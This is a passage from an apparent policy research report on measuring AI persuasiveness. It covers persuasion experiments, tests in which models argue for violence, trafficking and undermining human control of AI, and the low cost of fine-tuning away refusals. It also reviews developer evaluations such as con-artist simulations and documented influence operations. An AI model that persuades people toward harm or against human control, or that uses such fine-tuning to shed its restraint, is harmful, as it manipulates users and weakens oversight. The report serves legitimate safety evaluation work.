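The researchers in these studies paid people to take part, but getting people to take part would be the hardest problem for a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck" for using persuasive AI in the real world. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so they evidently didn't mind the conversations. However, they had signed up for a paid study, unlike someone who receives an unexpected political message.

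Much of the evidence also concerns conversations, while operations like CopyCop mainly publish articles. In the 2025 experiments, talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. The figures for conversations therefore probably overstate what the same model could achieve by writing fake news.

The effects also fade. A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants who had talked to debaters, canvassers, crowd workers and models about British policies five to ten months earlier. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier conversations also made no detectable difference when participants in the charity experiment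 received another £1 to donate or keep. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. Costello and colleagues measured belief only on the day, and could not ethically have left people misinformed for a month to test whether the effect lasted.

Because the effect fades, a single conversation is less likely to cause slow, lasting damage. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and none of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect. Some harms also require only a brief change of mind, such as when someone sends money to a scammer or votes the next morning.

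The actions in these studies were also small. Giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition has much less serious consequences than refusing a vaccine or handing over a company's passwords. Most tests of the more serious actions would be unethical, so a developer that sets a persuasion threshold will have to decide how well effects on minor actions predict effects on serious ones.

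## Experiments on models: how far restraint goes and how it is lost

Experiments on people can't show how persuasive models are on the most dangerous subjects, because it would be unethical to let a model try to talk real people into, for example, joining a terrorist group. Researchers can still test whether a model would try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) does this with the Attempt to Persuade Eval, in which the model under study talks to another model playing a skeptical person.

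The test counts attempts to persuade, whether or not they work. A simulated person's change of mind is poor evidence about a real one's, and Kowal and colleagues argue that failed attempts matter anyway. An argument that fails with one listener might succeed with another, and a model can easily repeat it to thousands of people. The test therefore measures a model's propensity to attempt persuasion when someone openly asks for it. In terms of the earlier worked example, it helps to estimate *r*, the chance of getting past a model's restraint, but not *c*, the harm the unrestrained model could do.

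The researchers wrote 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, claims that would undermine human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful. The last category covers physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual abuse of minors and torture.

In each conversation, the tested model is instructed to persuade the user of one statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. The conversation lasts three rounds. After each round, GPT-4o also judges whether the latest message was an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model checks for refusals.

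GPT-4o was sometimes both the judge and the tested model, which could have distorted the results. To check, three researchers labeled a sample of messages. GPT-4o's judgments matched their majority label for 84% of the sample, and for 77% of the messages on clearly harmful topics. The sample deliberately included many borderline messages, so agreement on typical ones was probably higher. When the researchers used other models as the judge or the simulated user, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74%. The test can therefore distinguish a model that usually complies from one that usually refuses, but it can't reliably rank models a few points apart.

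It also gives the same score to a half-hearted paragraph and a skilled appeal, because the judge could not reliably tell how strongly a model was arguing.

### Attempts by unaltered models

Every model argued for the harmless facts and opinions. Most also argued for the controversial claims, the conspiracy theories and the claims that would undermine human control. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which refused some requests in all three categories, and Llama 3.1 8B, which refused to argue for some of the conspiracy theories. The models differed much more on the clearly harmful topics.

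| Model | Response to clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini | Attempted persuasion on most |
| GPT-4o | Attempted persuasion on 59% |
| Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempted persuasion on about 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused on human trafficking, but made attempts on more than 15% of topics in some other groups |
| Qwen3-32B (open weights) | Often replied without either persuading or refusing |
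| o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 | Refused almost always |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open weights) | Refused almost always |

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to help with the same 100 harmful acts, rather than to persuade someone else to commit them. It refused every time. A developer that tested only requests for direct help would have recorded a 100% refusal rate for a model that argued for these acts in 59 of 100 conversations.

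OpenAI's models also broke rules in the Model Spec, one of the protections the company had named when it removed persuasion from its safety framework. For example, Kowal and colleagues found outputs that violated the Spec's ban on endorsing or justifying sexual material involving minors. A written rule evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, even when the developer hosts the model.

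For elections, the nearly universal compliance on controversial issues matters more than the results on violence, and it agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for ordinary political arguments.

### GPT-4o after fine-tuning

Kowal and colleagues next tested a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. They used the fine-tuning service OpenAI offers its customers, and the company's screening of training data did not stop them.

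| Harmful topic | Attempts before | Attempts after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 83% | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Mass murder | 48% | 93% | 38% | 2% |
| Sexual abuse of minors | 54% | 99% | 39% | 0% |
| Torture | 91% | 100% | 9% | 0% |

Across the five groups, the average attempt rate rose from 69% to 98%, and the average refusal rate fell from 27% to less than 1%. In the remaining conversations, the model replied without trying to persuade. The starting attempt rate of 69% is higher than the 59% in the comparison with direct help, presumably because the model's answers varied between runs.

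Removing refusals can damage a model in other ways, and a model that complies with every request but argues badly would be less of a concern. The researchers used a fine-tuning method meant to preserve the quality of the model's answers. They report that the altered model was about as persuasive as the original in separate tests with people, which is consistent with the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

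Unaltered GPT-4o already complied with most requests, so an operator would have gained fairly little from altering it. But fine-tuning removed nearly all the restraint it had, and the same loss would matter much more in a model with stronger restraint.

The worked example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that *c* is 100, that nobody monitors the model, and that the attempt rate is a fair estimate of *r*. Fine-tuning GPT-4o would raise the expected harm from 69 to 98, an increase of less than half. For a model that complied with 5% of requests, the same loss of restraint would raise it from 5 to about 98, or almost twentyfold. As developers get better at training models to refuse, a test of the unaltered model therefore becomes a worse guide to what an altered copy would do. (The real value of *r* is probably above the attempt rate even before any fine-tuning, since an actor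 who gets a refusal can reword the request.)

Llama 3.1 8B may be an example. It was among the most cautious models in the test, but anyone can download and retrain it. Hackenburg and colleagues made this small model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by adding a reward model. A developer that looked only at its refusals would have thought it one of the safest models in the group.

### Later models

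Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with models from late 2025 (*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the clearly harmful acts. They also refused 15% to 20% of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control, which earlier models from the two companies had mostly accepted. These results show that developers can train a capable model to refuse extreme persuasion.

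Google's Gemini 3 Pro did much worse. It attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics when set to do little reasoning before answering, and on about 25% when set to do more. A less forceful instruction lowered the rate only to 75%. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 35% in the same comparison.

Between the May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate of persuasion attempts fell by about 50 percentage points on both physical violence and sexual abuse of minors. Kowal and colleagues attribute this improvement partly to their having reported the problem to Google. A refusal rate measured on one version of a hosted model can therefore be badly wrong for the next.

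The follow-up did not test any models released in 2026 or any versions without refusals, so it does not show how GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 would behave after the kind of fine-tuning that GPT-4o received. Costello and colleagues tested slightly newer models and found strong restraint on conspiracy theories in GPT-5.2 but almost none in Claude Opus 4.6, so restraint has not become standard.

There is less evidence on open-weight models. In a five-week training project in early 2026, Begmuratov ran part of the test on four of them and found that they argued for 85% to 100% of 100 conspiracy statements. He also observed that safety training worked less well in small models in Uzbek conversations. A small student project can't settle either point, but the second suggests that a refusal rate measured in English might not apply to a campaign in another language.

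### The cost and durability of restraint

Removing a model's restraint is cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper, cites an experiment in which as few as ten training examples compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough to do this. Toh and Jain put the cost at under $200 for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

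These prices are for older models, and Tse and colleagues point out that retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But a propagandist can instead use a copy that someone else has altered. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

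According to Casper and colleagues, newer defenses meant to survive retraining have withstood only several hundred retraining steps when outside testers attacked them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fewer than 100 examples can reverse these defenses.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights would miss much of the problem, because customers can also fine-tune many hosted models. The experiment with GPT-4o supports this, and suggests that a company should test for persuasion before offering fine-tuning as well as before publishing weights. The two forms of access still aren't equivalent, since OpenAI could delete an altered GPT-4o from its servers.

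Restraint can also weaken unintentionally. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless subjects, much as a company might train a sales assistant. They then ran the Attempt to Persuade Eval on the model without telling it to persuade anyone.

| Topic | Unprompted attempts before training | After training |
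|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The increase for conspiracy theories is striking because the training data contained none, and the researchers had removed the deceptive arguments. The increase for harmful acts is small, and all the results come from a single training run on one small model. Still, a business that trained a chatbot only to sell more convincingly could end up with one that promotes conspiracy theories to customers who never asked about them.

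Under OpenAI's rule, fine-tuning a model that is below the High threshold normally requires no further measures. This is easier to defend for biology than for persuasion, because ordinary commercial training is unlikely to teach a model how to make a pathogen but may well aim to make it persuasive.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate a model's "safety gap", the difference between its dangerous capabilities with safeguards and without them. They cite evidence that this gap grows as models get larger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider malicious fine-tuning. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

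### Filtering the training data

If trained restraint is so easy to remove, a developer might instead try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous ability. This has worked fairly well for some knowledge of biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on the full collection of text and others on versions without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, most of them probably harmless.

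The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on other subjects. The effect of filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, more than ten times as many as attempts to suppress the knowledge after the original training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. The questions were also multiple-choice or similarly simple tests of related facts, so the results do not directly show how much the models could help someone make a weapon.

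Filtering worked here because the researchers could identify the relevant documents. A model needs specialized facts to answer questions about virology, and those facts appear in a limited set of texts that most users can do without. A filter for persuasive skill would have to consider a much wider range of texts, including campaign speeches, sermons, court judgments, charity appeals, restaurant reviews and online arguments. Removing all of these would probably damage the model's general grasp of language, and the model would still keep most of what makes it persuasive. In the experiments with elite debaters, the models' lead seemed to come from how many relevant facts they could supply, and a developer can't filter out facts about housing or taxation without making the model useless for ordinary questions about them.

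No published experiment appears to have tested filtering as a defense against persuasion, so its effect can only be inferred from research on other abilities. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Persuasion seems at least as hard to separate from useful abilities as hacking is.

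There is also evidence that other people could restore some of the skill. Dalmiere and colleagues made a small model more persuasive by fine-tuning it, and concluded that persuasiveness is trainable and separate from a model's ideological leanings. The model had already been trained on conspiracy material, so they did not test one that had never seen persuasive text. But if their result holds, a developer who managed to filter out persuasive writing could not assume that the model would stay unpersuasive after release.

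Filtering might still help against narrower forms of harmful manipulation. A developer could remove extremist recruitment guides or collections of fraud scripts, which are easier to identify than persuasive writing in general. The model might then be worse at imitating a recruiter's methods, although an operator who had such a guide could give it to the model.

A direct test could follow the design of *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one without the persuasive texts, and measure before and after further training how much each changed people's opinions on harmless topics.

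## Pre-release evaluations: whether a persuasion threshold can be measured

Until April 2025, OpenAI rated its leading models for persuasion before it released them. It rated o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 all Medium, although their scores on some tests differed widely. None of its tests compared a model with a "country-wide change agent", the standard for a High rating.

### OpenAI's earlier tests

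OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes four tests. One of them, ChangeMyView, uses a Reddit forum of the same name, where people post an opinion and credit anyone who changes it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, had its models answer the same posts, and asked people to rate each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. It used 3,000 ratings to estimate how often a randomly chosen model reply would beat a randomly chosen human one. The estimate for o1 was 80% to 90%, and OpenAI regarded anything above 95% as clearly superhuman.

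The raters were not the people who had written the posts. An outsider can find a reply persuasive even if it doesn't change the poster's mind, so the test measures how persuasive an argument looks to outsiders.

In another test, people judged which of two short political messages, written by different models for social media, was more persuasive. This ranks models but can't show whether either message would change anyone's mind. Without its mitigations, o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. OpenAI left out the released version, which refused to write the messages. That was the right choice, because a score of zero would have made the model look harmless even though it can write political messages about as well as GPT-4o.

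In the remaining tests, GPT-4o played the listener. MakeMePay casts the tested model as a con artist and GPT-4o as a mark who has just received $100. Over 1,000 conversations, OpenAI counted how often the mark paid and how much of the money it gave away. In MakeMeSay, the tested model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate". The tested model wins if GPT-4o says the codeword first and can't identify it afterwards.

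| Model | ChangeMyView | MakeMePay: mark paid | MakeMeSay: wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 80–90% | 27% as released, 24% without mitigations | About 20% better than GPT-4o |
| o3-mini | 80–90% | 79% without mitigations | 73% without mitigations |
| Deep research | 80–90% | 36% as released | 24% as released |
| GPT-4.5 | Not reported | 57% as released | 72% as released |

OpenAI didn't say what payment rate would have changed a model's rating. The two MakeMePay measures could also rank models differently. GPT-4.5 often asked for just $2 or $3, so it got paid more often than deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, but deep research collected more money in total. A fraudster would probably care more about the total, while someone who wanted as many people as possible to take a small first step would prefer GPT-4.5.

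### Refusals and maximum ability

OpenAI tested o1 and o3-mini with and without mitigations. The *Deep Research System Card* reports results only for the released version. OpenAI reasoned that the model did not refuse these tasks, so its scores represented its maximum capability. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* also omits results for the unmitigated version because the model did not refuse.

But a model can agree to play a con artist and then not try very hard. OpenAI found that o3-mini received fewer payments and less money with mitigations, but did not say whether the model had refused or just tried less hard. It later described GPT-4.5's payment rate of 57% as the highest, even though o3-mini had reached 79% without mitigations. GPT-4o may have changed between the two tests, but ranking models as released can easily produce a different order from ranking them by capability.

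In its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned to persuade, but none of the reported scores came from a version it described that way. OpenAI called the scores lower bounds and acknowledged that more fine-tuning or weeks of repeated contact might reveal greater persuasive ability.

MakeMeSay largely avoids the problem of refusals, since OpenAI's policies don't forbid a model from playing a word game. But the game has little to do with an election or a theft of secrets. MakeMePay is closer to real fraud, although its target is a model with imaginary money. OpenAI came to think that the tests missed much of the real risk, which also depends on personalization, distribution and repeated exposure.

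OpenAI based its rating of deep research partly on the argument that the tool was too slow, expensive and restricted for a mass persuasion campaign. That argument is relevant to the risk of releasing the tool, but it would no longer apply if OpenAI made the same model cheaper, even though the model's ability would be unchanged.

### Google DeepMind's trials in three countries

Google DeepMind instead measured the beliefs and actions of the people its model was trying to influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India). Each country had separate studies on public policy, finance and health.

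Participants rated their position on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers assigned about a third of them to each of these conditions:

- Explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive participants or invent information.
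- Control: participants read cards that made a one-sided case, and did not talk to a model.

Participants talked with the model for at least five exchanges, then rated their position again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see a financial adviser or stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two supplements and could consult an adviser or trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

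The researchers distinguished between strengthening a belief that a participant already leaned toward and flipping one from one side of 50 to the other.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Both model conditions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and explicit steering did best | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards |
| Belief flipped | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Explicit steering beat the other two |
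| Agreed to sign a petition or see an adviser | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Committed money | No significant difference | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |

Gemini's safety guardrails may partly explain its weak results in health. The researchers suggest that the guardrails made health conversations less engaging, and participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject. They varied the model's instructions but report no test of a version without refusals, so the health results don't show what such a version could do. The cards were also unusually effective in health, which would have made the model look weaker by comparison.

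Results from one country did not transfer reliably to another. Twenty-two of the 24 comparisons between India and either the US or the UK showed a significant difference. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action even though their beliefs strengthened less. A developer that tested only British people's opinions could miss a substantial effect on what people in India do.

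### Manipulative attempts and success

The study also measured propensity by counting how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. Another model, used only on the policy conversations, detected at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

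The model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but the two conditions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. An automated count of such cues would be much cheaper than a trial with thousands of people, but a poor substitute for one.

Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when it had disparaged other people or groups, or had made participants doubt their environment. These correlations don't establish cause. For example, the model might have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

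Under non-explicit steering, more than 90% of the replies contained none of the eight cues, yet the model still outperformed the cards on most policy and finance outcomes. Much of the efficacy reported in the study may therefore be ordinary persuasion by argument. This makes efficacy a useful measure of persuasive ability, but a developer setting a threshold for harmful manipulation also needs a rule for which changes of mind count toward it.

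The researchers did not study the use of a model as a tool for writing campaign material. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) described the study as providing a toolkit for measuring manipulation in the real world, but noted that behavior in the lab doesn't necessarily predict what happens outside it. Google DeepMind has released the study materials so that others can run the same kind of trial, and plans to study audio, video, images and models that act on their own.

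### The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind had already used a smaller trial to help decide whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the company's manipulation threshold. Of the 610 participants, 421 were in the condition where the model was told to persuade and could use manipulative techniques, and 189 were in a control condition that used cards instead. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

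Google said the manipulation results did not come near its alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. For hacking, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and set off the alert. It gave no such number for manipulation, so outsiders can't tell how much more persuasive the next model would have to be to set off the alert.

The lack of a significant difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro is also limited evidence that persuasiveness has not increased, because a trial of this size could detect a large effect but might miss a moderate increase from one model to the next. If about half the people in each group signed a petition, the margin of error for the difference between groups of 421 and 189 would be about 9 percentage points either way. The margin would be wider for flipped beliefs, since only people who start on the opposite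 side can count.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, whether or not it was told to persuade. Google DeepMind relied mainly on efficacy because its threshold concerns misuse, and a malicious user can tell the model to persuade. Outside testers tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. But Kowal and colleagues found that the same model, set to a low level of reasoning, usually argued for clearly harmful acts. The two tests used different prompts and definitions, so both results may be correct, but neither measures how persuasive the model is.

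xAI, whose August 2025 framework relied mainly on propensity, has moved toward measuring capability. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it assessed harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability (one with both legitimate and harmful uses), alongside weapons and hacking. It assessed malicious use and loss of control separately, by measuring the model's behavior.

### Simulated listeners

Models are much cheaper and faster to test on than people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, used model listeners to test ten recent models. It found that reasoning models were significantly better at persuasion than earlier generations.

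Training designed to make models less vulnerable to persuasion reduced the listener models' shifts in opinion by up to 62% without harming their general abilities. Such training is valuable if AI systems are going to negotiate with one another. The result also shows a weakness in the test, because a developer could apparently halve a persuader's score by changing only the listener. A threshold based on model listeners would need to use the same listener every time, and even then the score might not predict the effect on people.

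OpenAI encountered a mild form of this problem. It warned that o1-preview's results differed slightly from those it had published earlier, partly because it had updated the GPT-4o model used in the tests. When Google DeepMind replaced human participants with simulated ones, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently from real people.

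Simulated listeners can still help developers find models that deserve a closer look. Liu and colleagues' result would be a good reason to run a human trial on the newer reasoning models, but it can't replace that trial.

### Ceilings in human comparisons

ChangeMyView gave GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and deep research nearly the same score. They may have been equally persuasive, but the scale also leaves little room at the top. Suppose that ratings of model and human replies follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the model's average is *d* standard deviations higher. The chance that a random model reply beats a random human reply is then

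*P* = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A lead of 1.2 standard deviations gives a score of 80%, and a lead of 2.3 gives 95%. Doubling the lead again, to 4.6, raises the score only to 99.9%. A large improvement could therefore look trivial, and the 1-to-5 rating scale would compress it further because a rater can't give an outstanding reply more than 5.

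Using stronger human opponents raises a persuasion test's ceiling but doesn't remove it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models had already beaten elite debaters, so testing whether a model is "better than the best people" would no longer distinguish among the most persuasive models. Measuring the change in people's opinions against a control group avoids this problem because it doesn't require a stronger human opponent.

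Google DeepMind's measures use a control group but discard some information about how far people's beliefs moved. A participant who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having flipped, the same as one who moves from 5 to 95. Because the company's threshold refers to "substantially" changing beliefs, it would help to also report the average number of points people moved.

### The cost of an answer

Suppose a developer sets its alert threshold at 10 percentage points, so that the model reaches it if 10 more people in every 100 sign a petition after talking to the model than after reading the cards. A trial as large as Gemini 3 Pro's finds a difference of 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. The true effect could be as high as 15 points, so the developer can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind says that when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level,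 it applies safeguards as if the model might have. A developer that applied the same caution to this alert would treat the model as having reached the threshold.

To reduce the margin to 4 points, the developer would need about 1,200 people in each group, or 2,400 in all. Repeating the trial for each of three topics in each of three countries would take about 21,600 people, more than twice as many as in Google DeepMind's nine studies. A large company could probably afford this, but the trials would have to finish before each release, and checking whether the effect lasted a month would add a month to the schedule.

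Developers also release new versions quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out three months after the company's report on Gemini 3 Pro. The company's policy is to reassess a new version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, which it checks with tests of skills such as coding and reasoning. Those tests might not detect a gain in persuasiveness like the one between two versions of GPT-4o.

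### From an effect to a severe harm

Even with a precise result, a developer would not know how much harm to expect. In a hypothetical two-candidate election with 10 million voters, an operator gets 1% of voters to talk to a model. If 5% of those people switch to the operator's candidate and 40% of the switches last until election day, the operator gains 2,000 votes from the opponent and shifts the margin by 4,000. A model twice as persuasive would shift it by 8,000. But if only 0.1% of voters talked to the original model, the shift would be 400. An error in the assumed audience size can easily change the estimate more than the difference between two models.

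Google DeepMind explains how its hacking tests relate to harm better than it does for its manipulation tests. For hacking, it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts to estimate what each phase had cost and how much of the work AI might automate, so it can examine which costs a model would reduce. For manipulation, it drew on earlier research into possible harms and chose subjects where its experts thought severe harm was least unlikely, but it describes no comparable estimate of costs.

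Researchers could try the same approach with influence campaigns by estimating the cost of creating accounts, attracting an audience, keeping people in conversation and getting them to act. These estimates would give developers a reason to choose a threshold of 10 points over 5 or 20, although the threshold would not be exact.

### What a usable threshold would specify

A persuasion threshold can be measurable even if it doesn't precisely forecast harm, if the developer decides the following before seeing the results. The examples are illustrative.

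| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Version of the model | Refusals removed, with the best available prompts and tools |
| Setting | Conversations about voting, in each country where the model will be widely available |
| Listeners | Simulated listeners for screening, real people for the final result |
| Comparison | The same one-sided cards each time, plus an older model retested alongside the new one |
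| Outcome | Average change in opinion and a real action, measured again after a month |
| Alert | Top of the 95% confidence interval exceeds 10 percentage points for the action |
| Repeat tests | After any substantial further training, even if general ability hasn't improved |
| Link to harm | A published estimate of the audience an operator could reach and what it would cost |
| Response | Stronger monitoring for a hosted model, no publication of weights until further review |

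Current methods can supply most of these. The link to harm is the least developed, so a threshold set today would be easier to defend as a trigger for further study than as an automatic bar to release.

If the developer plans to release the model's weights, others could make the model more persuasive after release, so the developer would also need to set a lower alert threshold or try to make the model more persuasive before the trial.

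## Influence operations and persuasion outside the laboratory

A persuasion threshold needs an explanation of how a high test score would lead to severe harm, and the obvious place to look is what people have already done with persuasive models. A threshold doesn't require a past catastrophe, since developers test whether models could help create a deadly pathogen even though no AI-assisted pathogen has killed thousands of people. But a lack of visible damage is more informative about persuasion than about biology, because very few people try to make biological weapons, whereas governments, advertisers and criminals try to influence strangers every day and have had cheap access to capable models for more than three years.

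Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they have found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including networks that ran scams and hacking as well as influence operations. An AI company can read an operator's prompts but may lose sight of the text once someone posts it. Outside analysts such as Recorded Future can see the posts and websites but have to infer which model wrote them.

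Investigators usually can't tell whether a reader changed their mind, so they use the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which rates an operation from 1 to 6 by how far it spreads. An operation that stays on one platform is in Category 1, one that reaches several communities on several platforms is in Category 3, and one that gets into mainstream media is in Category 4. A widely seen false story could therefore get a high rating even if nobody believed it.

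### What operators use models for

The operations in the table come from Recorded Future's work on CopyCop and three reports OpenAI published in 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August.

| Operation and likely origin | Main use of the model | Reach |
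|---|---|---|
| Fish Food (Russia) | Posts and comments in several languages | Top of Category 3; many accounts had tens of thousands of followers |
| No Bell (Russia) | Articles and posts about African politics | Low Category 4; little impact on social media, but articles on African news sites |
| Trolling Stone (several countries) | Articles, translations and comments defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Low Category 4; single-digit engagement on Facebook, some articles in regional news |
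| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs (China) | Short comments and cartoons about US technology policy | Category 1; little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Low Category 3; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| CopyCop (Russia) | Rewriting news for fake websites | Often Categories 3 and 4, and Category 5 in the past |

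Most of this work required volume or fluency in a foreign language more than persuasive skill. Trolling Stone's instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The Burke Institute's operators asked ChatGPT only to promote articles, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies of existing work. A model that wrote fluent but unremarkable prose would have been enough for either operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda was about as persuasive as real covert propaganda, so even for propaganda articles, the main advantage of a model may be that it is cheaper.

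Fraud depends more on persuasion, because the victim has to hand over money. In a scheme OpenAI calls Date Bait, scammers who were very likely in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts or fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men who clicked and sent them to Telegram. There, human operators used ChatGPT to write emotional messages pressing them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers' own messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason people engaged with the scam.

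Some operators also tried to influence officials. Accounts that probably originated in China had ChatGPT write flattering, personalized emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, much as an intelligence service might recruit a source. OpenAI doesn't know whether the operators sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone replied. One success of this kind could matter more than many ignored posts, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

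Some of the worst conduct in the February report involved intimidation. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described campaigns against dissidents that included a fake obituary, forged documents and thousands of false complaints meant to get a critic's social media account restricted. A persuasion threshold wouldn't catch this, because a false complaint may work even if it is badly written.

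### Where the reach came from

In Fish Food, an influence operation that OpenAI linked to the Russian network Rybar, one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The tweets were worded differently, so the comparison isn't clean. But the same model wrote them all from the same instructions, and wording is unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold difference in views.

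Operators without an established audience mostly failed. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments.

The No Bell operation did better by getting its articles onto established news sites. Many appeared under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who does not seem to exist. The sites gave the articles an audience and some credibility that the operation's Facebook pages lacked. Trolling Stone also got articles into regional Argentinian outlets, but OpenAI couldn't confirm how, so the quality of the writing may have had nothing to do with it.

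Covert content sometimes spreads widely. In February 2025, Recorded Future cited a viral video that disparaged the US Agency for International Development and was attributed to another Russian network, Operation Overload. It saw the video as evidence that such networks could reach a large audience, but did not attribute the video's spread to AI.

### Altered models on operators' own machines

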